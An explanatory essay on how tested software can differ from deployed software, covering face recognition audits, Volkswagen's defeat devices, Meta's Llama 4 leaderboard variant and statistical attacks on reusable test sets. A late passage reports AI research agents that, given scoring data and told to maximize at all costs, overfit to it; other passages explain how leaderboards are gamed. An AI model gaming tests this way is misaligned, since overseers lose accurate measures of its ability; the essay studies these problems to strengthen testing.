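In February 2020 John Wagner, a senior official at US Customs and Border Protection, told a House committee that for searches at airports and seaports, the agency was using an earlier version of NEC's algorithm than the one NIST had tested. It planned to switch to the tested version, NEC-3, the following month, according to Nextgov's *CBP Is Upgrading to a New Facial Recognition Algorithm in March* (2020). At land crossings the agency used a separate NEC algorithm for one-to-one comparison, which NIST had not tested at all.

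Wagner also cited NIST's results in support of the program. According to GovCIO Media's *CBP's Facial ID Tech in Focus at House Hearing*, he said that "the NEC algorithm that NIST tested" had ranked first or second in most categories. This was accurate, but a listener could easily have thought he was describing the software in use at the time. The agency had already run images of 43.7 million people.

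At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the committee's chairman asked Charles Romine, who directed NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, whether NIST had reviewed the agency's existing technology or the next generation. Romine answered that NIST had "no independent way" of telling whether the algorithms vendors submitted were identical to those in use, according to the hearing transcript.

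The effect of the mismatch is hard to judge because the agency did not specify which earlier version it was running. If that version was as weak as NEC's June 2018 entry, NIST's result for NEC-3 would have been a very poor guide to it. But the agency was searching galleries of a few thousand people at most, which is much easier than searching 12 million. Its own figure, that the system failed to match 2% to 3% of travelers, was better evidence about the installed software than NIST's ranking. Wagner attributed those failures to conditions such as poor lighting, movement and old passport photographs.

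### What validation can and cannot prove

NIST's validation step could not have caught this mismatch, because it compares the developer's run with NIST's and doesn't check what runs on the customer's computer. If Acme submitted a slow, accurate build to NIST and sold a faster, less accurate one, the submitted build would pass, and NIST would publish an error rate that none of Acme's customers would get in practice.

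The same method could work if buyers took part. A tester could publish a few shareable photographs, along with the similarity scores that the tested version gives to pairs of them, to many decimal places. A police force would then run those photographs through its installed system and compare the scores. A clear difference would point to another version or a change in how the system prepares photographs. Agreement on every pair would be good evidence of the same network, because two neural networks trained separately will almost never agree to the sixth decimal place, but it would not show that the threshold is the same. The check requires a product that displays its raw scores, and it must allow for tiny differences between processors.

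### Crash tests use cars from dealers

The US New Car Assessment Program, which awards cars up to five stars for safety, tests ordinary production cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs the program, buys them from dealers as any driver would, so a manufacturer can't strengthen the test car without strengthening the cars it sells. The drawbacks are that the agency has to pay for each car it wrecks and usually can't test a model until it is on sale.

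Buying the product should in one respect work even better for software than for cars, because copies of a program are identical. But vendors of police face recognition negotiate contracts and configure installations for each customer, and they may recognize a government laboratory's order. NIST would also have to connect its test program to each product, which developers now do themselves. Cloud services with public accounts are easier to buy, as the outside tests of Amazon's Rekognition showed.

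### Manufacturers test, and the government checks a sample

The US government relies mostly on manufacturers to test the fuel economy of their own vehicles, usually with pre-production prototypes. Manufacturers report the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which confirms about 15% to 20% of them in its own laboratory, according to *How Vehicles Are Tested*, a page on the government's fuel economy website.

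A sample of this size can deter a good deal of cheating. If EPA chose 15% of results at random, a manufacturer would have an 85% chance of escaping detection if it falsified one result, but only about a 20% chance if it falsified ten (0.85^10). This assumes that the repeat test would expose a false result, which it would not have done for Volkswagen's diesel emissions.

Emissions rules already required more than prototype testing. Yacobucci (2015) explains in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that manufacturers had to certify vehicles before selling them and test more of them after production. EPA also tested a few dozen vehicles a year, choosing some at random and others because of complaints or earlier data. Neither the manufacturers' later tests nor EPA's revealed a problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars. The European system, which relied more on government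 testing before sale, missed it too.

The evidence came from a study of three cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure how much diesel cars polluted in ordinary driving. The university's engine research center had proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and received about $69,000, according to slides from CAFEE (2019).

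Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, describe how they fitted portable measuring equipment to the cars and drove them on five Californian routes, which included highways, city streets and a mountain road. They identified the cars only by letter, but CAFEE's slides name them. The federal limit for nitrogen oxides, the main pollutants at issue, was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometer:

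| Car | Standard laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except in the mountains (about 10 times) |

Some difference between laboratory and road emissions is normal. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said that emissions three or four times as high on the road would not be surprising, but that a factor of 20 indicated a different way of controlling emissions (WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017)). Compared with its own laboratory result rather than the legal limit, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road.

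Several details made an innocent explanation less likely. The road tests started with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, since cold starts usually raise them. The BMW, also a diesel, met the limit on most of the same routes. The Passat averaged six times the limit over nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, yet stayed below it at a steady speed on level stretches. Thompson and colleagues still limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not claim to have found a cheating device.

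Volkswagen at first told regulators that a software problem was to blame and that a voluntary recall would fix it. EPA eventually found that the cars' software detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, emissions reached up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, citing EPA's violation notice, reported that the software recognized a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software, and reportedly 11 million worldwide.

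In this case the submitted and deployed versions were the same. EPA could have bought a Volkswagen from a dealer, confirmed that its software was identical to the certified car's, run the standard test and found nothing wrong. Someone had to change the test conditions to expose the difference between how the car behaved in the test and on the road. EPA reached the same conclusion in September 2015, when it told manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its confirmatory testing (Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*).

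Volkswagen needed its software to detect the test because it had to submit the same kind of car that it sold. A face recognition vendor that builds a separate file for NIST already knows which file NIST will test, so it could raise its score without detecting the test and without breaking NIST's rules.

There appears to be no public case of a face recognition vendor hiding such a switch in its product. In the car industry, though, such accusations began long before the Volkswagen scandal. Yacobucci lists accusations against Chrysler and Volkswagen in 1973, General Motors in 1995 and seven makers of heavy engines in 1998. The ICCT later reviewed tests of European diesel cars built before on-road testing began there in 2017, and found suspicious emission levels in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. "Suspicious" meant above a threshold the ICCT set itself, so the finding doesn't prove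 cheating in each case. But it is a reason not to rely on a test whose conditions never vary when passing it is worth a lot of money.

### Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta reported a chatbot leaderboard score for a different version of its model from the one it released to the public. The leaderboard, LMArena (now called Arena), shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same prompt and ranks models by which answers people prefer. Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put that version in second place. The public version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

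LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers tended to be long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the scores for style, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. Meta said it had been experimenting (heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). Its head of generative AI also denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test sets.

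Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the company's published benchmark "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). Anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second got a different model from the one ranked, though the fall of thirty places probably exaggerates the difference in quality, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores.

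Outsiders noticed the mismatch within days, partly because Meta had described the tested version as experimental and anyone could download the released one. If a vendor sold its product only to police forces, few people outside those forces could make the same comparison.

### Ways to check the version

A tester or buyer has several possible checks, which differ in what they prove and what they cost:

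| Check | What a good result shows | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | The vendor says the versions match | A false or vague answer | Almost nothing |
| Cryptographic hash | The installed file is exactly the tested file | Different settings, software that detects tests | Low, if the customer has the file |
| Purchase through normal channels | How the product performs as sold | Later updates, software that detects tests | Price, delay and engineering work |
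| Contract clause | The vendor has promised a match and faces a penalty if there isn't one | Breaches that nobody looks for | Legal work, perhaps a higher price |
| Surprise re-test | The installed system did as well as the published result | Software that detects tests, if conditions never vary | Staff, access and test images |

Asking for the version number is always worthwhile. NIST's labels, such as NEC-3, number a developer's submissions and may not match the names of its commercial releases, so a buyer has to ask which release, if any, contains the tested algorithm. In the border agency's case, this information was enough to reveal the mismatch.

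A cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file, gives stronger evidence. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The tester could publish the hash of the file it received, and a customer could compare it with the hash of the installed file. The hashes would often differ for harmless reasons, such as the vendor having fixed a security flaw or replaced the code that connects the algorithm to NIST's interface. A separate hash of the file that holds the trained neural network would be better, since most of the accuracy depends on that file. Customers of a cloud service never have this file, so they would have to trust the vendor.

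Contract clauses can cover cloud services too. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page updated in April 2026, shows what such a clause might contain. A company that wants a leaderboard score for an upcoming model must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The score stays marked as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. (Companies may still test several unreleased variants privately, which is a separate problem.) A police force could ask its vendor for the same written confirmation, with a refund or the right to cancel if it proved false.

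Such a clause shouldn't lock the customer into the tested version. A police force that had insisted on keeping NEC's June 2018 algorithm would have given up a tenfold reduction in misses. A better clause would require notice of every update and a new test result after any change to the neural network.

A surprise re-test can be small if it only needs to catch large differences. Suppose the published miss rate is 0.31% and the tester runs 500 searches on an installed system, using similar photographs and a gallery of the same size. The tester should see one or two misses. A true rate of 3.2% would produce about 16, a count that would hardly ever occur by chance at the published rate. But 500 searches would be too few to distinguish 0.31% from 0.45%. The tester should use fresh photographs, because running the sequestered ones on a customer's system could expose them to the vendor.

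Re-tests are most useful on the systems that affect the most people. For emissions, Britain's vehicle agency aims to check a representative selection of the most popular vehicle types on UK roads (DVSA's *Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit* (2023)). For face recognition, a coverage table weighted by searches would show which systems to re-test first. Given what happened with Volkswagen, the tester should also vary the conditions, for instance by sending test photographs through the customer's normal workflow at unpredictable times.

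### The case for testing prototypes

Vendors can reasonably reply that a test limited to finished products would always be out of date. Prototype results show buyers what they will soon be able to purchase, and early feedback helps developers improve. NIST's record offers some support. After its feedback on the earlier phases of the 2018 test, ten developers, including NEC, at least halved their misses between June and October. Neural networks were improving quickly everywhere at the time, so it's hard to say how much of this was due to NIST.

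The border agency's experience also partly supports the vendors. NEC submitted NEC-3 in October 2018, and the agency planned to install it in March 2020. If the upgrade went ahead as planned, the published result was a useful preview of the software the agency would use on travelers 17 months after the submission, but until then it applied to software the agency wasn't using.

NIST could keep this preview and still help buyers by asking each developer to label its entry as either a prototype or a named commercial release. If a prototype later became a product, the vendor could confirm that in writing, with the hash of the neural network's file, and NIST would update the label. Buyers could then see which results came from software they could install today.

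## Limiting repeated submissions and tuning to the test

Even a vendor that submits exactly the product it sells can get too high a score by submitting many times. To reduce this risk, NIST accepts one submission per developer in each track every four calendar months. Grother and colleagues wrote in 2019 that one purpose of the limit is to "limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data".

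The limit has hardly changed since the continuous test began in 2017, when it was 120 days, according to Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing face recognition vendor test*. NIST's program page still lists it as four months for both recognition tracks and three kinds of face analysis, though NIST reserves the right to change it at any time.

Most developers submit far less often than the limit allows. Biometric Update reported that 296 developers had submitted 814 one-to-one algorithms by 2022, an average of fewer than three each. A company that used every opportunity could have submitted about fifteen. Results come back quickly, so developers can spend most of the waiting time working on the next version. In 2017 they had results within about ten days, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Prize Challenge 2017* page. On the same page, NIST suggested that companies planning to enter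 a prize contest first try their software in the ongoing test.

In the 2018 one-to-many test, by contrast, NIST gave developers technical feedback between the three phases. This feedback helps developers fix real faults, but it can also help them tune to the test, and the published results can't be used to distinguish the two effects. Developers with the same opportunity improved by very different amounts. At the strict threshold for searches without human review, NEC's best miss rate fell from 20.0% in June to 5.8% in October, while Microsoft's went from 15.8% to 15.6%.

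Developers in the continuous test still learn a lot from each attempt, because NIST reports error rates for whole collections, demographic groups and types of image. A developer could exploit repeated attempts by keeping the best of several results, some of which were lucky, or by using each result to adjust the next version.

### The luckiest of ten versions

Suppose a test has 10,000 items, and a developer has ten versions of a program that would each get 90% right in the long run. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one score, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. If the developer reports only the highest of the ten scores, that score will average about 90.46%, because the highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the mean.

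| Equally good versions tried | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of tries. It shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a test four times as large would halve the figures in the last column.

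These figures assume that the chance errors of different versions are independent. In practice, versions of one program mostly get the same items wrong. If the chance errors of any two versions had a correlation of 0.8, the best score of ten would be only about 0.2 points too high. Versions also differ in real quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine.

Picking the best of several submissions barely lowers the measured error rate in NIST's largest tests. NIST measured the 2018 mugshot miss rates on 154,549 searches. At a true miss rate of 0.31%, the standard error is about 0.014 percentage points. A developer could enter at most seven prototypes, and if all seven were equally good, the best would show a miss rate of about 0.29% by luck. NEC's miss rate fell from 3.20% to 0.31%, a drop more than a hundred times as large as that 0.02-point difference. Luck matters more in small subsets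 of the data, such as one demographic group photographed with one kind of camera, and wherever the leading products are nearly equal.

The rules also make it hard to benefit from luck, because NIST publishes bad results along with good ones. The main results page lists each developer's two most recent algorithms, whether or not they are its best. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave out an older algorithm that outperforms both. Buyers can look up a vendor's newer scores even if the vendor advertises its best old one.

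### Private variants on Arena

Arena, the chatbot leaderboard where Meta entered a different model from the one it released, had much looser rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Random comparisons collected from the site in early 2025 showed that companies were testing unreleased models under anonymous names. Meta had 27 such variants shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten. Arena did not require companies to publish the scores of variants they did not release.

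Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. As an experiment, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

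Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is true, since the margins were about 20 points either way and a gap of 17 is close to what chance would produce. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can keep the higher score benefits from that noise. With margins that wide, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains about 6 points on average.

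The two sides disagreed more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated variants differed in quality, and put the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The best-of-N arithmetic gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models would score about 14 points too high. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of comparisons, a small advantage but enough to pass several close rivals.

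Arena also correctly pointed out that the gain fades as new visitors vote on the chosen model, because luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. But readers can't tell from the new votes how many variants a company tried. Arena had first responded that it published scores only for models that companies released. Willison found this disappointing, since a company could still test dozens of models, release the top scorer and leave the rest unpublished.

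Arena also argued that picking the best model is good, and that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows. If the variants really differ, users do get a better model. But Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories, so private testing mainly helped large companies.

### When each result guides the next version

A developer that studies each score before building the next version can inflate its result much further. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. In a contest, for example, entrants might label thousands of items yes or no, and the organizer might score each entry on 4,000 of them. The attacker submits lists of random answers, keeps the lists that happen to score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on every item.

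Each list that the attacker keeps agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. After 1,000 random lists, the combined list would get about 61% of the 4,000 scored items right, and still only 50% of any others. The attacker has learned nothing about the task and has never seen an answer. Secrecy alone therefore can't protect a test that returns precise scores without limit. (At NIST's rate of three submissions a year, the attack would take more than three centuries.)

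If a developer fixes all k of its submitted versions in advance, the largest error among their scores on a test of n items grows roughly as √(log k / n). If it can choose each version after seeing earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k / n). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first quantity by about 1.7 and the second by 10. The tester would need a hundred times as many items to cancel a tenfold increase.

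Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, releases less information. It works as follows:

1. The organizer keeps a record of the developer's best released score so far.
2. It scores each new submission privately.
3. If the submission beats the record by more than a set margin, the organizer releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and this becomes the record.
4. If not, the organizer repeats the old record and reveals nothing else.

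Suppose the record is an error rate of 10% and the margin is half a point. Submissions with 9.8% and 14% errors both get the answer "10%", while one with 9.3% gets "9.5%". The random-answer attack then mostly fails, because most lists return no information and each new record is harder to beat than the last. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the best released score grows at most as the cube root of log(kn)/n, so even a very large number of submissions adds little error. However, halving this bound takes about eight times as many items, whereas halving √(k / n) takes four times as many.

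Choosing the margin in advance is awkward, so they also designed a version that sets the margin automatically. It releases a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. This threshold is lenient, since an improvement would pass it by chance alone about 15% of the time in a single comparison.

They then reran a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, using the original 1,785 valid submissions. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. That suggests honest entrants lose little, although this contest had shown hardly any overfitting.

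An entrant with several accounts can get around some of the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. In a government test, a company could do the same by entering through its subsidiaries. NIST makes this harder by requiring an organizational email address and a substantive company website.

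### Less overfitting than theorists feared

The attack shows what a determined cheat could do, but ordinary developers seem to behave differently. Image recognition researchers tuned their programs on the same public test images for about a decade, which should have produced severe overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the most heavily used benchmarks. They drew pictures from the original sources and followed the original selection and labeling procedures as closely as they could.

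Every program did worse on the new pictures, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking hardly changed. The pattern of losses suggests that tuning to the test was not the cause. If it were, the newest programs should have lost the most, since their developers had the most past results to learn from, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. The best ImageNet program fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, a much earlier one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

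The more likely explanation is that the new pictures were a little harder. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet set, which differed in how readily human workers had agreed that a picture showed the labeled object. Compared with the original set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the hardest version and 2.1 points higher on the easiest. A tester who sees scores fall on new data should therefore check whether some products fell much more than others before accusing anyone of tuning. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every program's score by about the same amount.

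Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison. It usually divides each contest's test data at random into a public part, on which entrants see their scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Since the two parts contain the same kind of data, a program that does much better on the public part has probably adapted to it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the top entries. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets, such as one with 400 public and 100 private items, or a split that was not really random, as in a contest on brain recordings where the organizers had divided the data by person.

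Roelofs and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on whether limiting the reuse of test data makes machine learning more reliable. That conclusion is too strong for government testing. Kaggle already limits how often entrants can submit, as Blum and Hardt noted, so the study shows only that little overfitting occurs with a cap in place. An error of half a percentage point, negligible in most contests, would also be larger than the entire miss rate of the best face recognition algorithms on good portraits.

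One explanation for the reassuring results is that developers behave as if they were using the Ladder, ignoring small changes in score and building on a new version only when it is clearly better. Another is that most serious programs resemble one another and make similar mistakes, which leaves fewer ways to fit the peculiarities of one test set.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related idea with AI agents that do machine learning research. They suspected that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, and so can't contain much information about particular test items. On eight tasks, including language modeling, one agent searched for a good method, and a second agent largely reproduced the result from a prompt of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Agents that learned only whether each attempt had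 set a new record did as well as agents that saw full scores.

The results changed when the researchers gave the agents access to the scoring data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents then did more than 10% better on the scoring data than on data they had never seen. Ordinary research habits offer little protection once a developer has both the data and a strong reason to exploit it, which is a good argument for keeping government test data away from developers.

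Language model benchmarks have a further weakness because they usually report scores on many tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the Ladder's protection can fail under these conditions. A model that sets no overall record may still be the best at some combination of tasks, so many more submissions give the submitter useful feedback. They attacked copies of four benchmarks with a program that sent each question to one of two language models, first at random and then according to which random choices had scored well. When the program received only new records in the overall score, it ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when it also received the task scores of each submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

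The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions per benchmark, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. NIST's four-month limit rules out anything close to those numbers. Still, its reports contain dozens of error rates for each algorithm, so experience with contests that publish a single score is only partly reassuring.

It is also unclear how much tuning on test data distorts a ranking if every developer does it. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes another recent experiment, in which researchers deliberately tuned a single model on test data and it climbed to the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. No earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every competing model this way. The order might stay the same even though all the scores were too high. A buyer could then still identify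 the best product, but could not tell from its score how often it will fail.

### Hidden photographs of a familiar type

Developers can prepare for NIST's photographs without seeing them, because they know what kinds of photographs NIST uses. NIST's interface passes the software a label for the type of image, such as "mugshot" or "wild" (press and amateur photographs), so that the software can adjust its processing. Passport photographs roughly follow a published international standard. Grother and colleagues also pointed developers to public collections with examples of mugshots and press photographs. NIST's fingerprint program itself supplies similar public data for practice, according to NIST's *Proprietary Fingerprint Template III Test Plan and Application Programming Interface* (2025).

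A company can collect millions of portraits, set some aside to imitate the NIST test, and try thousands of versions of its software on them before submitting one. Limits on submissions do not affect this. It is not cheating, because software that gets better at recognizing mugshots in general will also do better on mugshots that neither NIST nor the developer has seen, and a police force that searches mugshots gets the full benefit of that improvement.

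The benefit may not extend to other images. These are the shares of searches in which four of the algorithms from October 2018 failed to rank the right person first:

| Algorithm | Mugshots | Webcam pictures | Wild photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-3 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Microsoft-5 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Yitu-4 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Cognitec-3 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5.1% |

NEC-3 tied for first place on mugshots but was the worst of the four on wild photographs, behind an algorithm that missed three times as many people in mugshots. This doesn't prove that NEC designed it for NIST's test, since the company may have had customers with good portraits in mind or more such pictures to train on. But a buyer with press photographs or surveillance stills would have chosen badly from the mugshot results.

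Whether this specialization counts as tuning to the test depends on which images the buyer searches. An agency that searches mugshots will get better results as the test score rises, but one that searches pictures from social media may see no improvement. Testing on new hidden mugshots would not reveal the problem, because the software would do well on those too. The tester has to include other types of image, and buyers have to look at the results for the type closest to their own.

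Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models when they trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show that human voters would have reacted the same way. That objection is fair, but Arena's live questions are not entirely new either, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month.

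### What a tester can do

A cap on submissions is the simplest protection, and it works well against attacks that need hundreds of attempts. Its main drawback is delay. A developer that fixes a serious fault the week after submitting has to wait months for a new result, and so do its customers. The tester could allow an early resubmission for a documented fault, as long as it counted toward the cap. The tester should also apply the cap to a company and its subsidiaries together.

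The tester can remove the advantage of repeated attempts from a published score by holding back a reserve set and using it only once. Developers submit as usual and see results on the main test data. At the end of the year, each developer names one version, and the tester runs it on the reserve and publishes that score. Since nobody chose or adjusted the version using the reserve, its score isn't inflated by picking the best of many attempts. Kaggle does essentially this with its private data. A continuous test like NIST's has no natural end, so the tester would need a fixed date and a new reserve every year. This is expensive because suitable operational photographs are hard to obtain.

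Rotating the main test data limits how long developers can learn from one set. NIST already does some of this. It tests each developer's two newest algorithms on new collections as they arrive, and it introduced larger sets of fingerprints when it revised that program in 2010 and again after 2019. Rotation makes scores harder to compare across years, because even closely matched datasets can differ in difficulty. Models scored more than ten points lower on a careful copy of ImageNet than on the original. Running a few unchanged older algorithms on both the old and the new data would show how much of any change in scores came from the data. NIST would have to make an exception to do this, since it doesn't normally run older algorithms on new collections.

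Rounding scores gives developers less to tune with, but only if the rounding is coarse. Kaggle rounded scores to five decimal places, which did not stop Blum and Hardt's attack. On 4,000 items, rounding starts to help only at around 1.6 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues' results suggest that developers can make good progress with very little feedback. Buyers, however, need precise error rates, and a strict Ladder would mislead them whenever a product got worse. When Microsoft's miss rate rose from 0.45% to 0.52% in 2018, a strict Ladder would have kept showing 0.45%. A tester could avoid this by giving developers coarse results during development and publishing exact results for their final entry.

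Publishing every attempt takes the tester almost no extra work. Singh and colleagues urged Arena to ban score withdrawals and to limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. NIST already publishes every result, and readers can tell roughly from the sequence numbers how many attempts came before each one. Some companies may stay away if they can't hide a bad result. But when companies do take part, a reader who knows that a score was the best of ten on a small test can estimate how much of it was due to luck.

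## Checking laboratory results against use in the field

Even if a vendor submits exactly the product it sells, and only once, its customers may see many more errors than NIST did, because their cameras, databases and settings differ from NIST's. NIST's own results show part of this gap, since NIST runs the same software on several kinds of photograph. To measure the rest, somebody has to test whole systems, with cameras and people.

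### The same software on different photographs

In slides from June 2026, Grother listed the conditions under which a face search should always succeed. The algorithm has to be a recent, leading one, the person has to be in the database, and the enrolled photograph can't be too old. The image also has to be unmanipulated and within the "capture envelope", the range of head angles, lighting, sharpness and other conditions in which the software should work. One version of the envelope allows the head to turn or nod by up to 5 degrees and tilt sideways by up to 8, which fits a passport portrait but not someone walking through a station.

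Errors rise quickly when images differ from standard frontal mugshots. In the 2018 test, NEC-3 missed people nearly thirty times as often in press and amateur photographs as in mugshots. NIST searched the press and amateur photographs against one another, so the comparison reflects poor images on both sides. Side views were even harder. NIST found that a few algorithms could match them to frontal mugshots almost as accurately as the best software of about 2010 had matched frontal photographs. Error rates on frontal photographs had fallen about a hundredfold since then, so even these few algorithms missed people roughly a hundred times as often in side views as in frontal photographs.

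Newer software copes better with difficult pictures. For a demonstration in 2026, Grother enrolled his 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms, using pictures of himself from other years. He got strong first-place matches from several difficult pictures, including one with his head turned 90 degrees. With another picture, the algorithms failed to place him in the top 50, and with a third, only one algorithm found him, in 15th place. One man's photographs can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that the software now works on a wider range of pictures, though still not on all of them.

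NIST's current results for a single algorithm show a similar pattern, though only in ranks. In March 2026 Biometric Update reported that ROC_020, from Rank One Computing, had the fourth-lowest false non-match rate on mugshots and the fifth-lowest on border photographs. It came 14th in a category where the head in one photograph was turned by at least 45 degrees. A buyer with such images needs the error rates, because every algorithm does worse on turned heads and the rates could rise a great deal without changing the ranks.

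Poor images can also cause false matches. Grother showed that faces shrunk to 32 by 24 pixels can get high match scores against other people's faces, and that turning the head increases both false matches and misses. A police force that takes its threshold from results on good portraits and then searches grainy video stills may get more misses, and more false matches than the published rate implies. Automatic quality scores can't reliably screen out the images likely to cause these errors. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reported that poor scores did not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency.

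Like image quality, the time since enrollment affects accuracy, especially for people enrolled as children. Grother gave results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm on a gallery of 1.6 million travelers. Ten years after enrollment, it missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who had been enrolled as young teenagers. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60.

Laboratory data can also make software look worse than it is. NIST's mugshot collection contained tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the subject. After NIST (2021) removed these and some misfiled profile views, every algorithm's miss rate fell. In the 2019 report, one NEC algorithm's rate had already dropped from 0.31% to 0.13% once NIST excluded known cases of wrong labels, profile views and objects that weren't faces. A buyer should choose between the two figures based on how accurate its own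 records are. A police database with just as many clerical errors would produce a rate close to the higher figure.

### Differences between groups of people

The people in the photographs affect error rates too. In a 2019 study of demographic differences, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so for the other three they used country of birth instead and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

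False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by less than a factor of 3. On the application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data are part of the cause. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults. Some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives.

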